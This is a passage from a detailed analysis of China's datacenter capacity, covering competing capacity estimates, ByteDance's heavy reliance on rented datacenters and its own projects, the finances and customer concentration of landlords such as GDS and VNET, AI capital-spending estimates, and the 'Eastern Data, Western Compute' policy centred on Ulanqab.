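None of these differ by anything like a factor of 15. The free part of SemiAnalysis's report doesn't name the estimates behind that claim, but comparing different quantities can easily produce such a spread. For example, Arizton's *China Data Center Market* gives a "power capacity" of 4,420 MW in 2031. That would be far too low for a national total, since SemiAnalysis thinks ByteDance alone already occupies more. Arizton lists it beside an investment of $101 billion for the same year, or $23 million per megawatt, which is a plausible cost for building and equipping new datacenters. The 4,420 MW is therefore probably the capacity added during 2031.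 The total for all finished and planned datacenters in China, 74 GW, is about 17 times as large.

The main disagreement is between SemiAnalysis's 24 GW and the official 39 GW. Part of the gap comes from a difference in scope. SemiAnalysis says its global model covers colocation and hyperscale facilities, and its China model, built to the same standard, covered 60-odd operators at launch. It probably leaves out a bank's own server room or a county government's small datacenter, which the official count is meant to include. According to the academy, large and very large datacenters held 80% of the standard racks at the end of 2021. If that is still true, smaller ones account for about 8 GW of the 39.

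That explains roughly half of the gap and leaves 7 GW. The remainder could be larger, because most new datacenters are big and the share of small ones has probably fallen since 2021. It could also be smaller, because some large datacenters belong to banks, ministries or universities and are also outside SemiAnalysis's scope. The difference in dates doesn't explain the remainder, because the official count is for June and SemiAnalysis published its total later, in September.

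The rest of the difference is probably a mixture of generous counting by local officials and sites that SemiAnalysis has missed. Rystad's estimate of 32 GW is close to the 34 GW implied by the official rack count at the end of 2025. It could support the official figure, but only if it is independent, and Rystad may have started from the same statistics.

Even if China had 39 GW, it would still rank second in SemiAnalysis's figures, behind the United States and far ahead of any other region. Its share of the total across regions would rise from 22% to 31%, but that comparison would be unfair because it would include small server rooms only for China. The choice of estimate matters more for ByteDance's share of China's capacity, since its 4.8 GW would be only an eighth of 39 GW.

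## Why does ByteDance rent so much of the country's capacity?

SemiAnalysis attributes roughly a fifth of China's delivered capacity to ByteDance, nearly all of it rented. That share comes to about 4.8 GW, more than twice what SemiAnalysis finds in all of Latin America and about a third of its total for Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. The free part of the report doesn't give a more precise share. If "roughly a fifth" means anything from 18% to 22%, ByteDance has between 4.3 and 5.3 GW.

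The 4.8 GW figure covers all of ByteDance's computing in China, including the ordinary servers that store and stream video, so converting it into AI chips would overcount them. That much power would support about 2.7 million H100e at the density Epoch AI estimates for VNET's Ulanqab campus, but only if ByteDance had filled every hall with AI servers.

Some of the space ByteDance rents may not contain running servers. Everlyn and colleagues write in their subtitle that the largest hyperscaler "leases" a fifth of national capacity, so they probably count a hall from the day the landlord hands it over. ByteDance could still be installing equipment in the newest halls.

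### What ByteDance needs the space for

ByteDance's main app in China is Douyin, the local version of TikTok. It has to store and stream a huge number of videos and choose what each user sees next. ByteDance also runs the Doubao chatbot, which has 345 million monthly users, and Seedance, which Everlyn and colleagues consider the best video generation model available. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists several smaller AI products, including an image generator and an emotional support app, and reports that ByteDance has added AI features to all its main apps.

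There is still demand for ordinary computing. People familiar with the 500 MW order said ByteDance wanted both computing and storage capacity for Doubao and its other AI technology (Cao and Cai, 2026, *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance*).

ByteDance also sells computing and AI models to other companies through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. According to IDC figures in a news article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, ByteDance took nearly 13% of China's AI cloud revenue in the first half of 2025, second to Alibaba's 23%. Its share of the overall cloud market was only about 3%.

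ByteDance probably used most of its servers for its own apps in 2025. Its AI cloud revenue for the six months was $390 million, or $780 million at a yearly rate, which is far too little to justify running most of its 4.8 GW for outside customers. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that VNET's Ulanqab campus, which is equivalent to less than 5% of ByteDance's total, cost $8.4 billion to build and equip. The cloud business may have grown a lot since those six months.

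### Reasons to rent

ByteDance says little about its datacenters, so its reasons for renting must mostly be inferred. Its history offers the best clue. In 2021, Computer Weekly's *TikTok's take-off fuels hyperscale datacentre spend by parent company ByteDance* reported a Synergy Research ranking in which ByteDance had risen from obscurity to seventh in the world for datacenter spending in three years. Landlords were ready for such customers. Analysys Mason's *Established and emerging internet giants are driving demand for hyperscale data centres* (2020) describes how fast-growing internet companies were joining the established giants in buying large amounts of space in China.

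The most likely reason is therefore speed. VNET's first building in Ulanqab took about 15 months from land clearing to operation, according to Epoch AI's dates. A tenant that signs when a building is half finished avoids much of that wait, along with the earlier work of finding land and arranging power. In crowded areas, the landlord may also have a site with a power supply that ByteDance couldn't easily get for itself. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports that energy quotas and high electricity prices are expected to limit datacenter growth around Shanghai, which makes existing sites with power more valuable.

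Speed matters more when a company can't predict how much computing it will need. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE reported that Doubao had more than 100 million users. Nine months later, Everlyn and colleagues reported 345 million monthly users. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but it would have been hard to plan a construction program around either.

Renting also leaves more money for chips. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance had set aside about 85 billion yuan for AI processors in 2026. The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (2026) puts the company's planned capital spending for the year at 160 billion yuan, before talk of a much larger budget. Chips would take up more than half of that. The priority on chips is well sourced, but the idea that ByteDance rents to afford them is an inference, and it is weaker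 than it first appears.

Saving capital was probably a stronger reason to rent when ByteDance was smaller. It now looks like a convenience, because buildings are cheap compared with what goes in them. ByteDance's project in Datong, in Shanxi province, has a budget of $614 million for about 187 MW, or $3.3 million per megawatt. That almost certainly excludes most of the servers, because Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's Ulanqab campus, which includes AI chips, is $38 million per megawatt. At the Datong price, ByteDance could have built all 4.8 GW for about $16 billion. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) puts ByteDance's 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion.

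ByteDance may also rent because it wants servers in many places. iNews24's *'데이터센터 확장' 노리는 中 빅테크* (2026), citing the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, describes technology companies putting less demanding AI work in remote areas with cheap land and electricity, and more demanding work near cities. Renting lets a company use several landlords' sites at once without managing construction at each. This is again an inference, but it fits the places where ByteDance is known or thought to be a tenant.

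High vacancy and price competition among developers give ByteDance another reason to rent. A customer looking for hundreds of megawatts can get landlords to bid against each other, so the usual objection to renting, that the tenant pays for the landlord's profit, is weaker in China than in a market where space is scarce.

### What the other large companies do

ByteDance's reliance on landlords is unusual. Hyperscalers around the world own more than half the capacity they use, according to the Synergy figures. In China, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu use both rented and self-built datacenters, while Huawei builds almost all its own. That comparison comes from Datacenter Dynamics' coverage of the SemiAnalysis report, which both Bianews and ServerNews summarized. Neither summary gives percentages, so the rented share at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu could be anything from a few halls to a majority.

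Huawei was the first company to sign up for a datacenter in Ulanqab, in 2013, and opened it in 2016, according to Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026). Its campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 170 MW of IT capacity and could reach 351 MW in early 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* mentions an unconfirmed second phase that could bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings. Huawei fills the site with its own Ascend chips and also makes power equipment for datacenters. Because it supplies so much of what goes into a datacenter, it has less need to rent one, although this explanation is also an inference.

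Alibaba has been building in Ulanqab since 2018. DoNews' *“Token之都”为什么是乌兰察布* (2026) describes three plots there totaling nearly 600 mu (about 40 hectares). Two opened in 2022 and the third in 2024. Alibaba is now adding halls on one plot, due in 2027, for a cluster of Chinese-made chips that will train and run large language models.

Another campus named after Alibaba, at Zhangbei in Hebei province, has an estimated 169 MW. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* lists Alibaba as the owner of the chips. Alibaba probably owns the buildings too, but it could be renting them, since tenants also own the chips in rented halls. Alibaba does rent on a large scale, and Wallstreetcn's *草原上的“Token工厂”* (2026) describes it as the main customer of the landlord GDS.

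Tencent has designed datacenters for years. Everlyn and colleagues write that in 2014 it deployed the third generation of its modular design, in which workers assemble a datacenter from standard units. It also rents capacity. The Wallstreetcn article, which Tencent's own finance news service wrote, names Tencent as a customer of Envision, the owner of the Galaxy campus, so Tencent may be one of the "two internet giants" that Tan and colleagues mention as tenants there.

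It is less clear whether Baidu rents or owns its capacity. Huxiu reports that Ulanqab's big-data bureau lists Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek as companies that have put large-model training projects in the city. But a company can run such a project in someone else's building, and Huxiu thinks DeepSeek, the AI developer known for training strong models with few chips, has been doing so.

DeepSeek now plans to add about 1 GW in Ulanqab by building and renting at the same time, with the first part due online between late 2027 and early 2028. In April 2026 it began advertising for managers there to oversee datacenter delivery. Huxiu calls this a move from using other people's buildings to putting up its own. ByteDance seems to be making a similar move, but it is starting with much more rented space.

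### What ByteDance is building

The clearest case is the Volcano Cloud Taihang Computing Centre in Datong. Chen reported in early 2025, in *ByteDance to invest US$614 million in computing centre in China*, that the provincial authorities had approved the second phase, which a ByteDance-controlled company will operate. The plan has six two-storey datacenter buildings with 15,604 server cabinets of 12 kilowatts each, or about 187 MW in total. Datacenter Dynamics, citing the same report, gives 12,604 cabinets, or about 151 MW, but this is probably a typo.

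The 12-kilowatt cabinets are better suited to ordinary servers or thinly spread AI servers than to the densest AI equipment. The directory Baxtel lists one building at the computing centre as operational and built in 2025, but its listing doesn't show clearly which phase the building belongs to. The rest may have opened since.

ByteDance's own campus at Datong is consistent with SemiAnalysis's finding that the company rents nearly all its capacity. Even if the whole second phase were running, it would be only about 4% of ByteDance's 4.8 GW. ByteDance also rents space near Datong from the landlord ChinData. Both campuses have Taihang in their names, and an analyst who confused them could overstate how much ByteDance owns.

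ByteDance has also confirmed that it builds its own datacenters. On 17 June 2026, according to TMTPost, it published a notice seeking companies to test "self-built" datacenters in mainland China. Under the terms reproduced by Wallstreetcn, the chosen companies would check each building's documents and equipment, measure the performance and energy efficiency of the halls, and test whether all the systems worked together. Such testing is one of the last steps before servers can be installed in a datacenter.

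Each building in the notice would have between 22 and 60 MW of IT capacity. The six buildings in Datong average 31 MW, so some of the work could be there. But ByteDance probably has several projects in mind, because it asked for a pool of suppliers from all over the country and left the start dates open, which would be an odd way to hire testers for one site. The notice doesn't give the number of buildings, but it would take 80 of the largest size to match the capacity ByteDance already occupies.

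The evidence from company registrations is more ambiguous. On 21 July, ByteDance set up subsidiaries in Ulanqab and in Zhongwei, a datacenter hub in the Ningxia region. iNews24 reports that each has a little over 200 million yuan in capital and a business scope of "non-residential property leasing". That scope could fit either a company that owns datacenters and rents them to its parent or one that manages leases from outside landlords.

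The subsidiaries' registered capital doesn't settle the question either, because a subsidiary can borrow much more than that or never build anything. At Datong's cost per megawatt, 200 million yuan would pay for only about 8 MW of buildings. DoNews reports that ByteDance registered four other subsidiaries in Inner Mongolia in the first half of 2026, with a combined capital of 4.5 billion yuan. That happens to equal the Datong budget and would pay for about another 187 MW.

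In August, Volcano Engine also signed on to a group of projects in Inner Mongolia, as did the chip designer Cambricon and the state carrier China Telecom. The projects include computing centers and equipment factories, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. It is unclear which company would own which parts.

ByteDance will therefore likely own more of its capacity in a few years than it does now, but it is still renting. The VNET order alone is more than two and a half times the size of the second phase in Datong, and the biggest expansion under discussion may well be another set of leases.

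### The talks in Ulanqab

In September 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance was in talks to add 5 to 6 GW in Ulanqab. Bianews and ServerNews both describe these as talks with datacenter operators, which suggests that the operators would build and ByteDance would rent. DoNews writes that ByteDance plans to build a new campus of that size in the city's Jining district. A mix of building and renting is also possible, as with DeepSeek's plans. All three accounts rely on the Post's report, so they are only one piece of evidence that the talks took place.

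DoNews also links the campus to a $29.6 billion bank loan. This is doubtful, because Outlook Business quotes a source saying the loan was for projects outside China.

If the talks succeeded in full, ByteDance's capacity in China would grow from 4.8 GW to about 10 or 11 GW, more than twice what SemiAnalysis expects Chinese hyperscalers to lease abroad in 2029. If nobody else built anything, ByteDance's share of the national total would rise from a fifth to more than a third.

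Other companies are building too, however. Suppose that developers deliver all 20 GW of the dated pipeline, that this includes the Ulanqab capacity, and that ByteDance takes nothing else. ByteDance would then have 22% to 25% of 44 GW. In a market growing this fast, it could double its capacity and gain only a little share. Its share would be larger if it also took other parts of the pipeline, as it presumably will, given its order from VNET.

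The effect on Ulanqab would be much greater, because the city had about 1.2 GW online in 2025 and ByteDance would be adding four or five times that. ByteDance would need 83 to 100 buildings to reach 5 to 6 GW, even if each held 60 MW, the largest size in its notice. Epoch AI estimates that VNET took just over 20 months to get four buildings into operation.

ByteDance's new datacenters would also need a lot of electricity. At 60% load and a PUE of 1.15, which DoNews gives as typical for Ulanqab, they would use 30 to 36 TWh a year. That is around 40% of the 81 TWh that all the city's power plants generated in 2025, according to DoNews. By comparison, the city's internet data services used 4 TWh in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026).

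Zheng Zihao, who runs Envision's AI datacenter business, told Tencent's finance news service that very large deliveries in Ulanqab might have to wait until after 2028, because power and other infrastructure still needed time. His company competes for the same tenants and has reason to sound optimistic, which makes his caution more credible. Developers may also have to wait for permission, because the central government now requires national approval before construction starts on large projects, according to The Star. The rule is meant to limit speculative and duplicate investment. Even if ByteDance and the operators agree on all 5 to 6 GW, the government could approve only part of it.

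## Who owns the buildings, and who pays for them?

China's three state telecom carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, own about a third of the country's datacenter capacity, roughly 8 GW of the 24 GW SemiAnalysis counts. They had most of the market in the 2010s. According to the financial news site Bamboo Works, VNET built its early business as an alternative to them. It now runs more than 50 datacenters in over 30 cities.

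VNET and GDS are the only Chinese datacenter landlords listed in the United States. VNET had 1,007 MW of wholesale capacity in service at the end of June 2026. GDS reports floor area instead of power, but its power capacity can be roughly estimated. Its managers told investors that customers had committed to over 2 GW and had yet to move into 757 MW of it, according to Statementdog's call transcript, *GDS Holdings Limited (GDS) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), so customers were using about 1.25 GW. They occupied 79.2% of the floor area in service, according to Pulse 2.0's *GDS Raises Revenue And EBITDA Outlook*, so GDS probably had about 1.6 GW in operation. Together the two companies have about 11% of SemiAnalysis's national total.

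More than half of the country's capacity, around 13 GW, must belong to other landlords and to hyperscalers that build for themselves. The best-known unlisted landlord is ChinData, formally WinTriX DC Group, which S&P Global names among the biggest wholesale operators, along with GDS and VNET. Some smaller landlords, such as Sinnet, are listed in mainland China.

Energy companies are also entering the business. The wind-turbine maker Envision owns the Galaxy campus, and a consortium linked to the battery maker CATL agreed to buy about 38% of VNET for nearly $1 billion. That deal values VNET at about $2.6 billion, less than two years of its planned capital spending. BTW Media's *GDS Builds GW-Scale AI Cluster Powered by Green Energy in Ulanqab* argues that cheap, reliable green power is now harder for a landlord to get than land or fiber, which would give energy companies an advantage.

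Everlyn and colleagues write that GDS and VNET signed 1.3 GW of wholesale orders in the first half of 2026. This matches the companies' own reports of 470 MW for GDS and 862 MW for VNET, which total 1,332 MW. Everlyn and colleagues also estimate that the two landlords took barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed from 2024 to 2026. Outsiders can't check this estimate, because most of the other orders went to companies that publish much less.

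The two figures also can't be combined to estimate the size of the market, because the 1.3 GW covers all customers but only six months. If ByteDance is the unnamed internet customer that ordered 510 MW from VNET, and those orders are part of the one-third share, ByteDance and Alibaba together must have ordered at least 1.5 GW over the whole period. The true total is probably much higher, because GDS also won large orders from its three biggest hyperscale customers this year.

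### From a signed lease to full rent

A GDS sales agreement contains a "take-or-pay" commitment, so the customer must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. GDS then has up to a year to deliver the capacity, and the customer moves in over about another year, paying more rent as it fills the space. A customer that signs in January 2027 might receive its halls in January 2028 and not pay full rent until January 2029. BTW Media reports that AI orders now average more than 50 MW and contracts last 8 to 15 years.

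Customers often reserve more space at the same site when they sign a contract. GDS had 600 MW of these reservations in mid-2026. GDS must hold the space, though customers don't have to pay for it yet. GDS's founder, William Huang, said that over the previous 12 to 18 months customers had turned all the reservations they could into firm orders.

GDS's revenue is least protected during the move-in period. On the August call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked whether take-or-pay terms would protect that revenue if customers' chips arrived late. Daniel Newman, the chief financial officer, replied that the delivery date is fixed but the move-in period varies by contract, and that GDS tries to choose contracts with a short one. His answer suggests that customers often don't owe full payment until the move-in period ends.

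VNET's results show how much space customers can commit to before they move in. At the end of June, customers had committed to 96.3% of its wholesale capacity in service but had moved into only 73.9%. Landlords call the second figure the utilization rate, although it measures only occupied space. By the end of September, customers occupied 797 MW of the 1,127 MW in service, or 71%.

Those September figures come from *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026), an article in the markets newsletter Second Order that also describes who pays for the wait. GDS expects to do about 12 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) of construction in 2026, but to pay only 8.5 billion yuan in cash and owe suppliers the other 3.5 billion. Sean attributes this to an increase in building rather than weak demand. GDS has 2.6 times as much area under construction as a year earlier, and customers have already committed to 91.3% of it.

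### What happens when rent falls

GDS told investors that new capacity costs it about 20 million yuan ($3 million) per megawatt. It expects each megawatt in its order backlog to bring in 2.2 million yuan a year in EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. That is an 11% yield on the cost of the building.

Suppose a landlord builds 100 MW on these terms for 2 billion yuan and borrows 60% of the money, as GDS usually does. Assume the loan carries 4% annual interest, the building and its equipment last 20 years, and running costs are 280 million yuan a year. The table compares the landlord's original rent with a rent 10% lower.

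| Million yuan per year, building full | Original rent | Rent 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 500 | 450 |
| Running costs | 280 | 280 |
| EBITDA | 220 | 170 |
| Interest | 48 | 48 |
| Depreciation | 100 | 100 |
| Profit before tax | 72 | 22 |
| EBITDA yield on the building's cost | 11% | 8.5% |
| Profit on the landlord's own 800 million | 9% | 3% |

A 10% drop in rent cuts the landlord's profit by about 70%, because its costs stay the same. The landlord can still pay the interest comfortably, but it has much less reason to build another datacenter.

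Rents are falling, but the pace is uncertain. Newman expected GDS's monthly revenue per square meter to be 3% lower at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, with perhaps a similar fall in 2027. He said this was because more of GDS's business is now in new, cheaper locations and old contracts are still coming down to current market prices. The old contracts have about 18 months of adjustment left. Huang said current prices were stable.

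VNET's wholesale revenue grew by 29.3% in the year to the second quarter, while the capacity its customers used grew by 45.5%, so revenue per megawatt in use fell by about 11%. Some of the fall is due to timing, because space that customers took in June brought in little revenue that quarter, and some probably reflects growth in Ulanqab. VNET's retail customers paid 9.9% more per cabinet.

The gap between old and new business at GDS looks much wider than 3%. Its EBITDA in the second quarter was 1.41 billion yuan, or about 4.5 million yuan a year for each megawatt in use. That is twice what it expects from each megawatt in its backlog. The new sites may be cheaper to build, so the return on investment has probably fallen by less than half.

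GDS's third-quarter results fit this pattern. Revenue rose 10% but EBITDA only 3%, according to a note from the broker Daiwa summarized in 中金在线's *大行评级｜大和：下调万国数据目标价至20港元，重申“买入”评级* (2026). Power costs also squeezed margins at GDS and VNET. METROHK's *萬國數據季度轉盈為虧，蝕550萬* (2026) reports that GDS lost 5.5 million yuan in the quarter, after a profit of 712 million a year earlier, and that its shares had fallen nearly 60% since the start of the year. The earlier profit was half the size of a quarter's EBITDA, so it probably included a one-off gain. Daiwa cut its target price but still recommended the shares.

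Sinnet's profit excluding one-off items fell by 72% in the first nine months of 2026, to 40 million yuan, even though its datacenter revenue grew. 中财网's *光环新网IDC产能加速释放 利润拐点临近* (2026) cites analysts who blame price competition and the fixed costs of new halls that customers haven't filled yet.

Debt makes falling rent more dangerous. VNET owed 23.4 billion yuan at the end of June and had 7.2 billion in cash and short-term investments, leaving net debt of about 4.4 times its annualized second-quarter EBITDA. GDS gave a similar ratio of 4.7, but expects its new projects to carry debt of 5.5 to 6 times EBITDA. VNET plans 10 to 12 billion yuan of capital spending in 2026, around three times the EBITDA it expects for the year, so it will need to keep raising money. It had enough cash in June to cover the 4.2 billion yuan of debt due within a year.

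### Depending on one customer

Cao and Cai reported that ByteDance had ordered about 500 MW from VNET. According to the latest figures at the time, all of VNET's wholesale customers together were using 582 MW. VNET later reported 345 MW of orders from "a leading cloud service provider". If one company placed the 510 MW of internet orders, that company and the cloud provider account for 855 of the 862 MW that VNET signed in the first half of the year.

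VNET doesn't publish ByteDance's share of its business, but the available figures suggest it is at least 28% by capacity. At the end of June, customers had committed to 970 MW of VNET's capacity in service. Adding the two large buyers' 855 MW of new orders gives 1,825 MW, of which ByteDance ordered 510 MW. ByteDance's share would be higher if the 970 MW already included some of the new orders, or if ByteDance was already renting from VNET, as Bamboo Works reports.

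Wholesale brought in only 40% of VNET's revenue in the second quarter, and retail, which has thousands of smaller customers, brought in almost as much. The danger is greater for a landlord that does little except build for one or two very large customers.

A private-equity investor quoted by iNews24 described many datacenter companies as essentially rack-rental and financial-leasing businesses. The investor warned that they could suffer if they lacked stable long-term customers or if the supply of nearby datacenters grew quickly. Both are real concerns in Ulanqab, where several landlords are building at once and few companies could take over a 400 MW order if the original tenant left.

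GDS says its construction is backed by binding long-term commitments and that it is selective about customers and terms. It is also trying to diversify. Huang said GDS had won significant business from each of its three largest hyperscale customers and had begun working with "emerging AI leaders", although a couple of large companies still accounted for most new orders.

Take-or-pay contracts protect landlords well if ByteDance suddenly changes its mind, but offer less protection when the contract ends. A landlord that spent 20 million yuan per megawatt and earns 2.2 million in EBITDA per megawatt each year needs just over nine years of full rent to recover its spending, before interest. A 15-year contract is long enough for that, but an 8-year contract isn't. When the 8-year contract ends, the tenant could ask for a lower rent or, if it has built enough datacenters of its own, leave.

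Finding more customers helps only if they don't all cut back together. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are competitors, but they are expanding for the same reason, so disappointing demand for AI would probably hurt all three. The younger AI companies are even more exposed, and most have less money to fall back on.

### What the tenants spend

Landlords pay for only a small part of a working AI datacenter. GDS's $3 million per megawatt is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's Ulanqab campus with its AI chips included. The tenant pays nearly all the rest.

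Capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu totaled $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan, about half of the total, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts Tencent's share at 59 billion yuan. Tencent also made 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which it counted as an operating cost rather than capital spending, so the $20 billion understates what the three companies paid out.

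All three had negative free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) in that quarter, for the first time on record. Rhodium Group calculates that their combined free cash flow was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

ByteDance probably spends more than any of them, but its budget is known only from press reports. By May it had raised its 2026 budget from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion ($30 billion), according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). One of Feng's two sources attributed the increase to a greater commitment to AI and to higher prices for memory chips, so part of the extra money will buy the same equipment at a higher price. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that ByteDance was considering spending as much as $70 billion (about 475 billion yuan).

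### Rhodium's estimate of the total

Rhodium Group expects China's AI capital spending to double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion) in 2027. These conversions work out to different exchange rates, 6.7 yuan to the dollar for 2026 and 6.2 for 2027.

Rhodium also puts growth for 2027 at 39%. That matches the dollar figures, which rise from $139 billion to $193 billion. In yuan, 39% growth would raise 932 billion to almost 1.3 trillion, so "over 1.2 trillion" is true but low.

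The estimate is based on 13 companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three carriers, two AI developers and four landlords. ByteDance isn't one of them, but Rhodium calls ByteDance's larger budget the biggest contributor to this year's growth, so the total must include it somehow. Rhodium almost certainly didn't use the figure of $70 billion (475 billion yuan) for ByteDance. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year. If they spend the same again, adding 475 billion for ByteDance would leave only about 40 billion for the other ten companies, and GDS and VNET alone plan to spend around half of that.

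Other estimates for 2025 suggest that Rhodium's total is reasonable for the largest companies but too low for the whole country. Its growth rate implies a 2025 total of about 460 billion yuan. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) reports a university forecast of 490 billion for the big technology companies and the carriers. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (2025) reports that Bank of America forecast as much as 700 billion for all of China.

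Rhodium puts China's spending at 15% to 20% of the US level. Its figures of $139 billion for China and about $800 billion for the US give 17%. If Rhodium assumed ByteDance would spend 200 billion yuan this year and the company instead spent the full $70 billion, China's share would rise to about 22%.

China seems to be catching up a little. An earlier Rhodium estimate, quoted by the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026), put US companies' datacenter investment in 2025 at about ten times that of Chinese companies. The new figures put it at about six times in 2026, although the two estimates may not count the same things.

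State plans don't change the comparison much. In June, Bloomberg reported a plan for 2 trillion yuan of datacenter investment over five years. Trivium China (2026) pointed out that officials had announced the same sum in January 2025 and that it comes to only about $60 billion a year. The sum was also a projection of total investment, so it probably includes money the companies in Rhodium's survey already planned to spend.

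### Where the money comes from

The large technology companies have so far paid mainly from their profits and savings. Moody's, as reported by Caixin Global (2026), considers their large cash balances a key strength and thinks they could issue more bonds. Rhodium finds that Chinese AI companies rely on bank loans and share sales, and have not yet turned to bonds. In the United States, five hyperscalers borrowed a net $163 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly through long-term bonds.

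Alibaba's profit fell by 75% in the second quarter, and it then raised about $10.2 billion by selling new shares. Rhodium thinks continued expansion will depend on the stock market, and that weak household spending threatens the e-commerce and advertising profits that pay for much of the AI investment.

Landlords borrow more of the money they need. GDS arranged 4.9 billion yuan of new loans and refinancing in the second quarter, mostly from mainland banks, which Newman called "highly supportive". It also sells finished datacenters to a real estate investment trust, a listed fund that owns property and pays the rent to its shareholders. GDS can use the proceeds to build more datacenters, but it gives up part of the future rent. As of August, regulators had not yet approved the trust's first purchase since its listing.

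If the technology companies ran short of money, they would probably first cut back on placing new orders with landlords and converting reservations into firm orders, because their existing commitments are binding. GDS would then have to finish and finance the halls already under construction while its customers moved in slowly.

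## Is government policy moving datacenters west?

More than half of China's datacenter project pipeline is now in the north and northwest, according to research by the energy analysts BloombergNEF that The Star reported in September 2026. BloombergNEF expects this region to pass Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centers by 2028. By 2030 it could have a third of the country's live capacity (computing equipment in active use). The central government has wanted more datacenters inland since 2021, but companies also had commercial reasons to go there.

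### The plan and its tools

In May 2021, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and three other central agencies published a plan for a national network of computing hubs. By February 2022, they had approved eight hubs and ten datacenter clusters and launched the project as "Eastern Data, Western Compute" (EDWC). About 80% of the country's computing was then in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, according to Irene and Nick's article for the ChinaTalk newsletter, *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, which is very critical of the policy.

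| Hub | Clusters | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Near big eastern cities |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze Delta demonstration zone, Wuhu | Near big eastern cities |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macau | Shaoguan | Near big eastern cities |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Near big western cities |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Remote |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger, which includes Ulanqab | Remote |
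| Gansu | Qingyang | Remote |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Remote |

The slogan is misleading, because only half the hubs are remote. Under the 2021 plan, the hubs near big cities would mainly serve the users around them. The remote ones would take work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backups, from all over the country.

Governments can make inland sites more attractive. Hub status brings investment and preferential access to digital infrastructure, according to The Star, and local officials often offer cheap land and favorable power arrangements. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, also issued an opinion supporting the Inner Mongolia hub, especially its Horinger cluster, China Daily (2025) reported.

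Governments can also make it harder to build in the east. Before EDWC, the authorities had already banned building or expanding datacenters in six districts of central Beijing, according to Analysys Mason. Energy quotas now limit growth around Shanghai.

The 2022 approvals made hub status conditional on average rack occupancy of at least 65% and a PUE below 1.2 in the remote clusters and below 1.25 in the others. New datacenters in the north and northwest must also get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Operators can meet this rule by buying green energy certificates, so a datacenter can run on coal power on a windless night and still comply.

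The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, adds another motive. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), planners now see computing as a way to use surplus wind and solar power in the west. They want to connect datacenters directly to wind and solar farms. The landlord Centrin Data already does this in Ulanqab, with 300 MW of wind and solar power and a dedicated 16-kilometer line.

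### Policy or market?

In the free part of their report, Everlyn and colleagues write that EDWC and hyperscale AI demand are together moving the industry inland. They don't say there how much each contributes.

Irene and Nick think EDWC has changed little. In their view, Chinese companies mostly build on the cheap outskirts of rich eastern cities, as companies do elsewhere, and the government has given this pattern a slogan. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk describes EDWC as "companies doing whatever they were going to do anyway".

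Their main evidence is a ranking of provinces that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published in 2025. The top three, Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, are all in the east. Guizhou is fourth and Inner Mongolia fifth, but the other two remote hubs, Gansu and Ningxia, aren't in the top ten. But the ranking covers existing datacenters, many of which predate the policy, so it is weak evidence of where companies have built since 2022.

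The change in a region's share is a better test. According to two China Daily reports, Inner Mongolia had 116 exaflops of AI computing power in July 2025 and 297 in May 2026. Measured against the ministry's national totals for June of each year, its share fell from 15% to 14%, because the national total grew slightly faster. Exaflops are a poor measure of datacenter construction, and the dates don't match exactly, but a large shift toward the region should have been visible by then.

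The Qingyang cluster in Gansu is a possible counterexample. Officially it has more AI computing power than Ulanqab, although that figure is hard to reconcile with Qingyang's small number of racks. If the computing figure is right, a remote hub has done much better than Irene and Nick's ranking suggests.

The evidence for a move inland is much stronger among unfinished projects. Tan and colleagues report 25 GW of announced datacenter projects in Inner Mongolia. SemiAnalysis counts about 50 GW of undelivered capacity nationwide, so if the two figures cover the same kinds of projects, Inner Mongolia has about half of that capacity. That share is roughly consistent with BloombergNEF's finding.

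### Ulanqab

Most of Inner Mongolia's growth is in the part nearest Beijing. The Horinger cluster, which includes datacenter parks in Ulanqab and in the regional capital, Hohhot, had 92% of the region's computing power in May 2026. Ulanqab is 240 to 350 km from Beijing, depending on the source, and less than two hours away by high-speed train. Zhangjiakou, the cluster in Beijing's own hub, lies between the two cities.

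Ulanqab therefore fits both accounts. The government counts it as part of a western hub, but a company in Beijing can use it as it would a site on the city's outskirts, despite the much greater distance.

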